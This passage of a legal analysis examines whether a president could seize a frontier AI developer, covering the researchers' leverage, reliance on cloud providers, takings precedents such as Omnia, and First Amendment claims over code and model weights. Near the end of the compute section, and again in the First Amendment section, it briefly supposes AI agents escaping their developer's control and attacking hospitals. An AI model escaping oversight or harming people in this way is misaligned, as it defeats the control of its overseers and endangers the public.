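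### Truman's request to draft the railway workers

In May 1946, six years before the steel seizure, two of the twenty railway unions went on strike while the government was operating the railways. On 25 May Truman addressed both houses of Congress and asked for authority to draft into the armed forces everyone "on strike against their Government" (Truman Library, 1946). During the speech, an official handed him a note saying that the strike was over.

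The House passed Truman's bill anyway, within two hours and by 306 votes to 13, according to Preis (1946), a socialist journalist who despised the bill. The Senate took several days. It removed the draft clause by 70 votes to 13 and then passed the rest by 61 to 20, according to The Charlotte Labor Journal (1946), a union newspaper. Truman renewed his request in June, but the bill never became law.

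Even without the draft clause, the Senate's version would have let the president seize industries and the attorney general ask courts to end strikes in them. Union leaders who did not try to call off a strike could have gone to prison for a year. Senator Claude Pepper of Florida claimed that the bill would make it unlawful for one person to quit a job in a seized plant. Two of its supporters, though willing to break strikes, did not want to defend a ban on resigning, and they angrily insisted that the bill covered only people who stopped work together.

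The votes are an imperfect guide to what Congress would do in an AI emergency, because the senators voted after the trains were running again. Frightened legislators might go as far as the House did in one afternoon.

Truman's own conduct is more useful to a court. He announced, without asking Congress for permission, that the Army would run the trains if the strikers stayed out, but he asked for a statute to draft the strikers. A president today could order military engineers to work on a model that the government lawfully held, but would need Congress to draft Anthropic's engineers. Even if Congress agreed, officers could make drafted researchers come to work but could not make them produce good ideas.

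### Clearances, visas and pay

Without a draft, the president would have to rely on indirect pressure. His strongest constitutional claim is to control over access to national security information. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court traced this authority to his role as Commander in Chief and said that it did not depend on an act of Congress. He could therefore decide who works on a classified government project.

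The government can use this power to remove researchers from a project by revoking their clearances, but not to stop them from resigning. It also doesn't reach most of a developer's research, because the executive order on classification lets officials classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that somebody produced for it. A president who had seized the company might claim that he now controlled its research and could classify it, but that claim would fail if the seizure was unlawful.

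Researchers could not reveal lawfully classified information in their next job. But it would be hard to separate a secret method from a researcher's general skill, such as the ability to recognise a failing training run, which the researcher would still have after leaving.

The government can use visas to put pressure on particular researchers. jhallard says a meaningful share of frontier researchers hold temporary visas such as the O-1, for people of extraordinary ability, or the H-1B, for skilled workers. Officials could speed up renewals for companies that cooperate and delay them for others. Congress has given the executive wide discretion over immigration, so such pressure would be easier to defend than a seizure, unless it was plainly a punishment for a company's views.

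The threat of losing a visa works only on researchers who want to stay in the United States. A researcher who loses a visa has to leave and could join a foreign developer, taking along the knowledge the government wanted to keep from rivals. The deemed-export rule carries the same risk. Officials can use it to bar foreign researchers from the work, as they did with Anthropic's foreign staff for two weeks in June, but not to make them keep doing it.

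The government would also have difficulty using pay to keep researchers. Its general pay scale stops below $200,000 a year, far less than leading researchers earn. The president could leave them on the company's payroll, as Truman did with the steelworkers, but much of their pay comes in shares, which investors might value less once the government was in charge. The president would need Congress to provide any public money to make up the difference.

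### Leaving for a rival or starting a new company

A president might let researchers resign but forbid them to work for a competitor. The Thirteenth Amendment would probably not prevent this, since a person barred from one employer is not forced to work for another. Courts in many states enforce similar restrictions in reasonable noncompete agreements.

The president would still need legal authority to hold researchers to noncompete agreements, and California, where most of these companies are based, makes nearly all such agreements void. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the president had ordered state courts to reopen certain criminal cases to comply with an international court's ruling. The Supreme Court applied Jackson's three categories and held that he could not override state law in this way without Congress.

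Congress also let companies sue over stolen secrets in federal court through the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, but it did not let judges prevent a person from taking a job. Any conditions a judge puts on the job must rest on evidence of a threatened theft, "not merely on the information the person knows". If a judge cannot keep a researcher from joining a rival because of what the researcher knows, a president acting without a statute would struggle to do so.

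The government has more power over moves abroad. In October 2022 the Commerce Department required Americans to get licences before supporting advanced chip production in China, so some American engineers in the Chinese industry stopped work. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court let the State Department revoke the passport of a former intelligence officer who was exposing American agents. Both actions rested on statutes. A president could probably use such laws to stop an engineer from joining a Chinese military laboratory, but they would not let him stop a move from Anthropic to OpenAI.

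The president also could not easily stop researchers from founding a company, as former OpenAI staff did when they created Anthropic. He might make it harder for them to get chips or government contracts, which could matter more than a legal ban because a new developer needs enormous computing power. But the founders could still take their experience to any established company that had the chips.

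### When AI does more of the work

The government's dependence on researchers may be temporary. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, and the company estimates that by August 2026 AI was completing 26 per cent of research and development work with only high-level human supervision.

The research figure of 26 per cent matters more here, because writing code is only part of what makes a researcher valuable. jhallard says the scarce skill is choosing experiments and working out why a training run fell short. At 26 per cent, people were still closely involved in about three-quarters of the work. For a time, automation could even make each departure more damaging, because an engineer who directs many AI agents takes away the judgement that all the agents' work depends on.

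If the trend continues, however, the balance of power will change. jhallard contrasts a developer that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers with one in which 15 executives oversee largely automated research, which would look much more like a defence contractor. The government knows how to put pressure on executives, through board seats, regulation and personal liability, and it could replace those who refused. jhallard raises the possibility that the government waits until the company no longer depends on people who might walk out, but also thinks that the last 50 people might keep their leverage indefinitely, and says that nobody inside the companies knows whether they will.

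Automation also makes know-how easier to seize. An engineer's advice to a colleague on how to rescue a training run may go unrecorded, but if the engineer gives the same instructions to an AI agent, the company's servers can store them along with the agent's results. A government that took those records would acquire some of the knowledge that used to leave with the staff.

A president's dependence on the researchers limits a seizure both constitutionally and practically. The Thirteenth Amendment protects the researchers, not the company, so it would not stop a president from taking the offices, the files or the controlling shares. Congress could reduce that protection by enacting a draft, but a president could not do so alone. The practical limit is that a seizure may destroy much of what the president wants from it, because researchers could quit. Automation could weaken that limit within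 a few years without any change in the law.

Justice Black did not ask in 1952 whether government operation of the mills would work, and the constitutional objection to seizing an AI developer would be the same whether its employees stayed or left. Departures would matter more if the president relied on an emergency. Under *Mitchell v. Harmony*, officials must show an urgent need for the property they take. The company could submit sworn statements from its engineers that they would leave, and a court might then doubt that taking the company would meet the emergency. Those statements would carry less weight if the president wanted only to stop the company's work, because he would not need the engineers.

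## Rented computing power and the third parties a takeover must reach

When Truman seized the steel mills, he had to give orders only to the steel companies, because they owned their furnaces and land. Most frontier AI developers train and run their models on computers owned by other companies. A president who took over such a developer would need those companies to cooperate, even though they had no part in the dispute.

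### Who owns the machines

When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it said that developing its models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Cloud providers, companies that rent out computing power over the internet, own most of the data centres and chips on which Claude runs (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

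Anthropic's spending commitments have grown since the first filing in October. By 10 November they totaled $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after 30 September 2026. The table lists the main cloud contracts, using figures from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and Zinner (2026), *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

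| Supplier | Commitment | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | As above, or for any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
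| SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft the minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. It is also setting up its own data centres under the name Anthropic Direct, but Forlini reports that partners will provide the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, while Anthropic pays $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Even at those sites, other companies would own most of what officials wanted to seize.

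Google, Amazon and Microsoft are also Anthropic's competitors, investors and customers. Zinner reports that their agreements with Anthropic cap Amazon's stake at 12 per cent and Google's at 14.99 per cent, though each can waive its cap. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares. Their influence therefore comes more from the computing power they rent to Anthropic than from their shares.

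OpenAI depends on other companies in much the same way. In late 2025 it agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon, and Sam Altman said its commitments totaled about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

Google is the main exception because it designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and runs its Gemini models largely in its own data centres. A single order to its parent, Alphabet, would therefore reach both the models and the machines. But the same data centres also run Google's search engine and serve its cloud customers, including Anthropic, so a president who seized them to control Gemini would also control some of Anthropic's computing power.

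### What an order to the developer would control

If a president modelled his order on Truman's, addressed it to Anthropic alone and told its managers to run the company for the United States, the order would achieve a lot before the government needed anyone else's cooperation.

A developer uses rented machines through an account with the cloud provider. The account's administrators can start machines, move files and lock other people out. If they obeyed the seizure order, they could give officials the same rights within minutes, and the provider might not notice. Officials could then run Claude, change who may use it or start copying the weights.

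Developers encrypt their model weights, and a machine needs the right key to read them. The keys may be stored in the cloud provider's equipment under the developer's control, or on devices that the developer keeps. An order to Anthropic would reach them in either case, provided the employees with access cooperated. An order to the cloud provider alone might give officials only files that nobody at the provider could read.

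Anthropic's lawyers would tell Amazon that the officials had no right to use the account, and government lawyers would say they did. Standard cloud terms let a provider suspend an account it considers a security risk, though a customer of Anthropic's size negotiates its own terms. Amazon could also ask a judge whose instructions to follow through interpleader, a procedure in which someone holding property that two parties claim makes them argue their claims in court. If Amazon froze the account in the meantime, the president would need a separate order compelling it to restore service.

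Officials could log in to rented machines without taking possession of the data centre. To guard or inspect the machines, or to stop the provider from switching them off, they would have to give orders to the building's owner. The power supply, cooling, network and technicians at such a site also serve other customers. Soldiers who took over a data centre to secure Claude would therefore also take control of facilities that the cloud provider uses to serve companies that had never dealt with Anthropic.

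Kahn lists Nscale, a British company, among Anthropic's suppliers. Officials with Anthropic's passwords could use a machine in Europe as easily as one in Virginia, until the operator or its government disconnected them. The president could not seize a data centre abroad, so he would have to persuade a foreign government to help. Some governments might be slow to do so, because an American order cut off foreign customers' access to Fable 5 overnight in June 2026.

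Anthropic's contract for computing capacity from Microsoft began only in November 2026, and Microsoft hands over the capacity in stages. Anthropic has also reserved TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. Officials who ran Anthropic would inherit contracts for machines that had not yet been delivered. Sean notes that Microsoft told investors in October that some of the capacity it rents from others was arriving late. To get the capacity sooner, officials would have to order Microsoft, Google or a chipmaker to put the government ahead of other customers.

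A president could therefore control the existing model with one order and cooperative staff, for as long as the cloud providers went along. He could also move a copy to computers that the government already rents. A 2022 contract lets the Pentagon buy up to $9 billion of cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle over several years. That might be enough to run a model for military users, but Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone. To train the next model, the government would need the developer's suppliers.

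The suppliers would also expect payment. A seized Anthropic would presumably keep doing business in its own name, as the steel companies did, and would owe them an average of about $194 million a day over the first year. The DPA's Title III fund, at its $750 million limit, would cover less than four days of these payments.

Anthropic could pay the bills itself at first. Sean puts its cash and short-term investments at $131.9 billion on 30 September, and it raised another $81.3 billion when it listed in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, but Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that it still made an operating loss. Kahn points out that many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice, while most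 of its own commitments are fixed. Google can also defer some of the financing it has promised if Anthropic's revenue falls short of agreed targets. If a seizure drove customers away for long enough, the president would have to ask Congress for money and would then face Justice Douglas's argument about paying for a taking.

### Omnia and the losses of bystanders

A takeover would cost the developer's customers and suppliers money, and the main precedent on such losses also involves steel. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923), Omnia, a trading company, had acquired the right to buy 18,000 tons of steel plate from the Allegheny Steel Company during 1918, below the market price. In October 1917 the government requisitioned Allegheny's entire 1918 output. Officials told Allegheny not to fill Omnia's contract and threatened to take over the whole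 plant if it tried. Omnia put its loss at $990,000 and sued for compensation.

Justice George Sutherland accepted that Omnia's contract was property and that the government would have had to pay for taking it. But the government had dealt only with Allegheny. It had taken the steel without acquiring Omnia's right to demand delivery, so the contract was "not appropriated but ended". Sutherland added that the government had taken over railways, mills and shipyards during the war, and that on Omnia's argument it would owe money for "an appalling number of existing contracts".

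A business that built its software on Claude would be in Omnia's position if officials cut off its access to make capacity available for the military. It probably could not recover from Anthropic either. In *Texas Co. v. Hogarth Shipping* (1921), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a government's valid requisition of a ship excused the owner from a private contract to charter it for a voyage.

Cloud providers would lose nothing as long as the government kept Anthropic running and paid its bills. But if the government shut the company down, Google, Amazon and Microsoft could lose much of the $276.2 billion in minimum payments that Anthropic has promised them. Under *Omnia*, the government would probably owe them nothing, because it would have given orders only to Anthropic.

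The result changes if the government takes over the contract and uses it. In *Brooks-Scanlon Corp. v. United States* (1924), officials had requisitioned a ship in August 1917, when it was about 19 per cent complete. The buyer had already paid $419,500 of the $831,630 price, and ships of that kind were then worth about twice the contract price. Officials ordered the shipyard to finish the vessel to the buyer's plans, kept the benefit of the buyer's payments and paid only the balance. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had "put itself in the shoes of" the buyer and so had taken the contract, and that it owed what a willing purchaser would have paid for the buyer's rights.

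Computing capacity that Anthropic has reserved but not received looks more like the unfinished ship than like Omnia's steel. If officials told Microsoft to deliver that capacity to the Pentagon on Anthropic's terms, they would be using Anthropic's place in the queue and its agreed price, and they would have to pay for both. If compute were scarce at the time, the contract could be worth far more than Anthropic had spent on it.

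In *Omnia*, Sutherland also assumed that the officer who issued the requisition had legal authority, and noted that two acts of Congress could have supplied it. A president without a statute could not make that assumption. Sutherland stated the rule for losses "resulting from lawful governmental action", so if a court held the seizure of an AI developer unlawful, the government could not rely on *Omnia*. But the bystanders might still go unpaid, because the government generally compensates owners only for takings that it authorised.

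A company that cannot expect payment, whether or not the seizure is lawful, has good reason to ask for an injunction at the start. Justice Black's reasons for deciding the 1952 steel case early would help a cloud provider that sued alongside Anthropic. Providers might hesitate to sue, though, because the government is also one of their customers.

### Pressure on a developer's suppliers

A president might not need to seize anything if he could persuade one of a developer's few suppliers to act for him. Amazon's part in the events of June 2026 suggests how that could happen. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House that led to the export-control letter. CEPA, a foreign-policy institute in Washington, also names Amazon as the trusted partner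 behind the complaint.

Amazon rented computing power to Anthropic, owned shares in it, lent it money, bought from it and competed with it. Amazon was also the source of a complaint that led officials to act against Anthropic. Kessler, the export-control chief, denied that a phone call decided the matter, and there is no public evidence that Amazon threatened to cut off Anthropic's computing power or that officials asked it to. But suppliers learn things about a developer that the government does not know, and Anthropic has warned investors that its suppliers may use what they learn to compete with it. A supplier can also benefit when officials restrict its customer's product.

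Hegseth tried a more direct form of pressure in February, when he announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the Pentagon, so his statement, taken literally, would have forced them to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The formal designation was narrower, and all three kept offering Claude to other customers. If they had cut ties with Anthropic instead, it would have lost most of its computing power without a physical seizure.

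Some of this pressure would be hard to challenge in court. From early 2027 SpaceXAI will be able to end its contracts with Anthropic on 90 days' notice, and Zinner estimates that they will by then be worth about $3.1 billion a month. SpaceX earns a great deal from government launches, so officials could push for the contracts to end, and the company could cite commercial reasons that nobody could disprove. jhallard adds that officials could press chip suppliers to deliver to more compliant developers first, which would slow the others over months without a government order for a court to review.

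The law limits this kind of pressure when officials use it to punish opinions. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the association sue over its allegation that a New York official had pressed insurers to drop it because of its views. A developer making a similar claim would have to prove that officials threatened its supplier, and the supplier might not want to testify.

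A supplier that gave in to government pressure might have no claim to compensation. After the First World War, the owners of the ship *Betsy Ross* sought payment for a contract to carry ore that they said the government had cancelled. The U.S. Supreme Court found that the owners' own acts had made the contract impossible to perform, and that the government had requisitioned nothing. A cloud provider that cut off Anthropic after a phone call from the White House could likewise be denied compensation, and Anthropic could sue it for breach of contract.

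### Orders to companies outside the dispute

The government's lawyers could argue that none of this affects the president's constitutional power. Steel companies also relied on railways and power stations that belonged to others, and that was not why Truman's order failed. Under *Omnia*, harm to outsiders is an ordinary result of a lawful requisition. And if the president seized only the two shares that control Anthropic, as Porcaro suggests he might, the company would keep its contracts and its suppliers could continue to serve it.

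This argument is right about a short seizure that the suppliers accept, and about copying, since officials could copy the weights through the developer's own account. In both cases, the developer's dependence on suppliers means that the president has more people to persuade and more can go wrong, but the legal question is still whether he may give orders to the developer.

The argument fails once the president needs to compel a supplier. If a railway had refused to deliver coal in 1952, the mills would still have had their stocks and furnaces. A cloud provider can stop a developer's work in seconds, so a president who planned to run the company for long would have to bind its provider too. An order to Amazon to keep its data centres at the government's disposal would be very close to what Truman did. A data centre, like a mill, is a large industrial plant that a private company owns and operates,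 so Amazon's lawyers would not need to argue about whether software resembles steel.

Cloud providers such as Amazon would have an easier case than the steel companies had. The steel companies were parties to the wage dispute that led Truman to act, while Amazon would not have refused the government anything. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act permits seizure only after a refusal, and Title I of the DPA lets the president allocate facilities while it remains in force. Congress has therefore addressed data centres more explicitly than model weights, and a president who bypassed those statutes to commandeer a data centre would probably be in Jackson's lowest category.

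Such an order would also be difficult to limit. Officials who controlled a provider's data centres to secure Claude would have power over the other businesses that rent space there, and the same reasoning would apply to the provider's chip supplier and electricity company. Jackson objected to treating the president as commander in chief of the country's industries, and a chain of these orders would come closer to that than seizing a single AI company. Relying on third parties therefore weakens the president's claim of inherent power most when the aim is to keep a developer running and train new models against its suppliers' wishes.

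The informal pressure also weakens the claim, because a court applying *Mitchell v. Harmony* would ask why the president urgently needed to take over the developer if a provider could disconnect a dangerous system at the government's request.

The president would have a stronger case if AI agents on rented machines had escaped their developer's control and the provider refused to disconnect them. An order to the provider would affect a company outside the original dispute, but it could leave the rest of the data centre alone, and the refusal would give him a reason to act against that company.

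## First Amendment limits on controlling code and model weights

The steel companies had no free-speech claim in 1952, because rolling steel does not express anything. A frontier AI developer has at least an arguable one, because it writes code, publishes research, decides how its model should answer people, and says publicly what it thinks governments should not do with AI. The First Amendment says only that Congress may not abridge "the freedom of speech", but courts apply it to presidents too. A developer that won on this ground would not have to prove that the president had exceeded his powers, and Congress could not make the order lawful by authorising it afterwards.

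A company can lose a challenge to presidential power and still win on free speech, as Anthropic did in 2026. On 27 February, during the dispute over military use of Claude, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic sued, arguing among other things that neither Congress nor the Constitution authorized the order. In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this *Youngstown* claim because Anthropic had not shown that Trump had clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. But she held that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Her ruling does not predict how a *Youngstown* claim against a seizure would end, because ordering agencies to stop using a company's technology is a much smaller act than seizing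 the company.

Lin's ruling concerned Anthropic's statements. A president who seized the company's code and weights would raise the harder question of whether they count as speech.

### Code that people read and code that machines run

The argument that code is speech comes from disputes over export restrictions on encryption in the 1990s. The State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, publish his encryption program, Snuffle, or the academic paper that explained it. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) recounts how Bernstein sued and won. The trial judge thought that source code, which people can read, was as expressive as mathematical or musical notation. She extended the same protection to object code, the version that computers run.

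An appeals panel also ruled for Bernstein, but only on source code. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. The government objected that it was regulating what the program did, not what it expressed. The panel replied that a program can do something and still express an idea, and that Snuffle's source code was expressive enough to deserve protection. The full appeals court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government let Bernstein post his work before the court ruled. The opinion is therefore not binding, though other courts have cited it often.

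In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case brought by a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment covers source code. It added that judges should consider the code's practical function when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs had some protection, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did.

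When the government restricts conduct that carries a message, courts apply a test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. The rule must be within the government's constitutional power, serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and restrict expression no more than necessary. The government often passes this test, known as intermediate scrutiny. When a rule targets speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a rule narrowly tailored to serve it. The government usually fails that test.

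Under the *O'Brien* test, a regulation must be within the government's constitutional power. Courts rarely need to discuss this condition because the government is normally enforcing a statute. A president without a statute would have to show that his order met it, and the company could use it to bring the *Youngstown* argument into the free-speech case. The president's lawyers would say that the condition refers to the powers of the federal government as a whole. The Court did not need to settle this in 1968 because O'Brien had broken an act of Congress.

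Rozenshtein thinks people who say "code is speech" misread *Bernstein*, which established only that something can be code and still be speech. He borrows an example from Orin Kerr. Handing someone a new kind of padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make padlocks speech. If it did, the First Amendment would also protect robbing a bank to show how it is done.

The argument for First Amendment protection of a developer's training code would be fairly strong under the *Bernstein* panel's approach. Engineers write the code in languages that other engineers read, and they share it to discuss methods. AI writes much of it, which weakens the claim that the code expresses an engineer's ideas. But people still review it, and the panel cared about human readers as well as human authors.

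### The dispute over weights

Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code because nobody reads them. Rozenshtein compares a toy model's source code, which anyone who knows a little Python can follow, with its weights, a list of numbers that even a skilled engineer cannot interpret by looking. People use weights to make a machine do something, so he classifies them as non-speech. He allows two exceptions. A ban on distributing weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model, just as the government could not ban a video game by banning its object code. Someone might also publish weights as a protest against AI regulation, in which case a court would apply the *O'Brien* test.

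In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) also conclude from the same cases that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues instead that model weights have a stronger claim to protection than algorithms. Algorithms are instructions, he says, and courts have long let the government restrict the spread of instructions for things like making drugs or evading tax. Weights, in his view, are data that encode a huge body of text, which is speech in the ordinary sense. People chose that text and decided how much each part should count. Courts protect editors who select and arrange other people's writing, and Paradis sees no reason for that protection to end once a computer has turned the selection into numbers.

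He responds to the objection that nobody can read model weights by arguing that the First Amendment protects compact discs, whose pits nobody can read, and music, which has no literal meaning. He also suggests training one model on Fox News transcripts and another on MSNBC transcripts. He argues that the two would give very different answers, so the choice of data must have put a point of view into the weights.

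The example is persuasive for political opinions but much less so for the abilities that would make a president want a frontier model. A model's skill at breaking into networks does not express its makers' views, even if the same file also contains those views. The comparison with a compact disc is also limited, as Paradis partly concedes. A disc stores a copy of a particular recording, whereas weights can produce contradictory statements depending on what a user asks.

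Paradis relies heavily on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court's main recent statement on algorithms and speech. Florida and Texas had restricted how large social media platforms could remove or rank users' posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But a majority also said that a platform engages in expression when it compiles and curates other people's posts, even if software applies its rules to billions of them. Texas wanted to change the mix of views on the platforms, but the majority said a state may not interfere with private speech to produce a balance it prefers.

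*Moody* supports protection for a working model better than for a file of weights, because a platform shows its selection to readers and weights on a disk show nothing to anyone. The justices were cautious even about working models. Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wondered whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves moderation to an AI tool that uses a language model to decide what counts as hateful.

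A federal judge in Florida faced a similar problem in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide, and the company argued that its chatbots' words were protected speech. Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared" to hold that they were at that early stage of the case. She did let the company assert its users' own right to receive information. The ruling binds no other court, but a developer could also assert its users' rights if judges would not treat a model's answers as the company's speech.

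How much these arguments matter depends on what a president might do to an AI developer, because the First Amendment restricts how the government treats expression, and some ways of controlling a company barely affect expression.

### Copying the weights for the government's own use

A developer's speech claim would be weakest against an official who copied the weights and kept them secret, because the developer could still publish its research, run its model and criticise the president. A court would probably not apply even the *O'Brien* test unless the developer first showed that the copying had burdened its expression.

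*Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978) suggests that a developer would struggle to block a seizure of its code and model weights on First Amendment grounds. Police with a warrant had searched a student newspaper for photographs of a violent demonstration. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not forbid the search, although judges must apply the warrant rules with special care when the material is expressive. If officials had no warrant, the developer would have a stronger argument under the Fourth Amendment.

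The company's First Amendment claim could be stronger if officials copied users' conversations along with the weights. The company could then argue that people would stop asking a model about sensitive subjects once they knew the government was reading their chats. The claim could also be stronger if the government published the weights, because that would take away the company's choice about whether to publish its own work. The Supreme Court has said that freedom of speech includes the freedom not to speak, but the company would still have to persuade a judge that releasing weights is speech.

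### Taking over the model's operation

The company's First Amendment claim becomes much stronger when officials decide how a model answers millions of people. The company would compare itself to a newspaper whose editors the president had replaced. Its argument is vulnerable to the doubt Conway raised about whether a chatbot's answers are anyone's speech. The president's motive would be the weak point in his defense, because it would largely determine which test a court applied.

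If the president took over Anthropic to make Claude friendlier to his policies, a judge who accepted that Claude's answers were protected speech would apply strict scrutiny, and *Moody* would make the order very hard to defend. The First Amendment might not apply if he instead took over a data centre because AI agents running there were attacking hospitals. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop that prostitutes were using, because the reason for closing it had nothing to do with books.

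Most cases would fall between these, and the best guide to them is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had passed a law banning TikTok, a video app with about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and unanimously upheld the law. It applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress had acted to stop China from collecting data on Americans, a reason that did not depend on what anyone said on the app. It also deferred to Congress's predictions about what China might do.

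A president's lawyers would cite that deference and point out that the law forced a change in who controlled a major platform for speech. If the president seized a developer to keep its weights from foreign spies, his reason would also be unrelated to the content of the model's output.

But the differences from the TikTok case favour the company. The president would not have Congress's judgement behind him. Unlike TikTok's owner, Anthropic's owners are not subject to the laws of a foreign adversary. The TikTok law required a sale to another private owner, who could then have carried any content on the app. A seizure would give the government control of a model that people consult about politics, health and law, which is the danger the First Amendment exists to prevent. Under intermediate scrutiny, a judge would ask why officials needed to run the model when guarding the servers would have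 protected the weights just as well.

### Forbidding the publication of weights or research

An order not to publish is a prior restraint, a ban that takes effect before anyone speaks. Courts presume such bans are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Nixon administration asked judges to stop two newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court refused, six to three. Justice Potter Stewart thought the government had to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation. Justice Thurgood Marshall thought it decisive that Congress had considered and declined to give the executive this kind of power. His reasoning is very close to the majority's in *Youngstown*.

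The government came closest to winning such a case in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how the hydrogen bomb worked. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren of Wisconsin forbade publication while the case continued. He reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would infringe its rights, but a mistaken ruling against the government could lead to nuclear annihilation, which would end everyone's rights.

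A president who wanted to suppress AI research would cite that comparison of risks. The rest of the ruling would help him less, because Warren relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which let the government ask a court to stop people from revealing bomb designs. Warren used that statute to distinguish the Pentagon Papers case. No similar act covers AI research, so a president acting alone would have no specific law behind him, just as the Nixon administration had none when it lost that case.

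The case is a weak precedent even for a president who has a statute, because it ended before any higher court reviewed the injunction. In September 1979, while the appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. The injunction had lasted about six months and stopped being effective as soon as someone else published. An order silencing one AI developer would have the same problem when other laboratories, including foreign ones, were working on similar methods.

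Mark and Scher consider a system for classifying AI research a classic prior restraint, because research papers are plainly speech. They think it could survive only if the government convinced a court that misaligned AI posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They are more hopeful about requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model. Courts accept some licensing of expression if the procedure protects the applicant. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly and to go to court promptly to defend a refusal.

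If an order covered only the weights, the government could reasonably hope that courts would apply the *O'Brien* test, or no First Amendment test if judges follow Rozenshtein. The government's case would be weaker if the order also forbade engineers to describe how they had trained the model, because that would restrict ordinary scientific writing. At companies such as Anthropic that already keep their weights secret, the limits on research would matter more than the limits on weights, because the government would mainly be silencing researchers. The order would most affect developers that release weights for anyone to download. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models.

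The company could lose some of this protection by contract. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book because he had published it without the agency review he had agreed to in writing. Researchers who accept similar terms for classified work would have trouble escaping them later. But a president who seized a company could not assume that its employees had agreed to such terms.

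### Forcing a company to retrain its model

The First Amendment also stops the government from making people say things. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), a web designer who planned to sell wedding websites objected to a Colorado anti-discrimination law that would have required her to make them for same-sex couples. The Supreme Court held that Colorado could not compel her to create expression she disagreed with. Both sides had agreed that her websites would be expressive, so the Court did not have to decide what counts as expression.

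*The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, which Özden wrote as a law student, applies the decision to Claude. Anthropic's staff write a long document, which the company calls a constitution, setting out the values it wants the model to have, and then train the model on it. Özden argues that both steps are expressive. Writing the document clearly is, and training involves judgement because researchers decide when the model refuses too much or too little and when it has become preachy. On this argument, an order to retrain Claude without its refusals would compel Anthropic to make an expressive work that contradicts its beliefs.

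The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other groups had made a related argument in a brief supporting Anthropic. They relied on *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), in which the Supreme Court held that schools could not force children to salute the flag, and treated Claude's answers as the expression at stake. Özden points out that if only the answers count, the government could order Anthropic to retrain Claude and hand over the new weights, perhaps under the Defense Production Act, and then run the model itself. The answers would come from the government's system, so Anthropic would not be speaking. An argument based on the training would still apply in that case.

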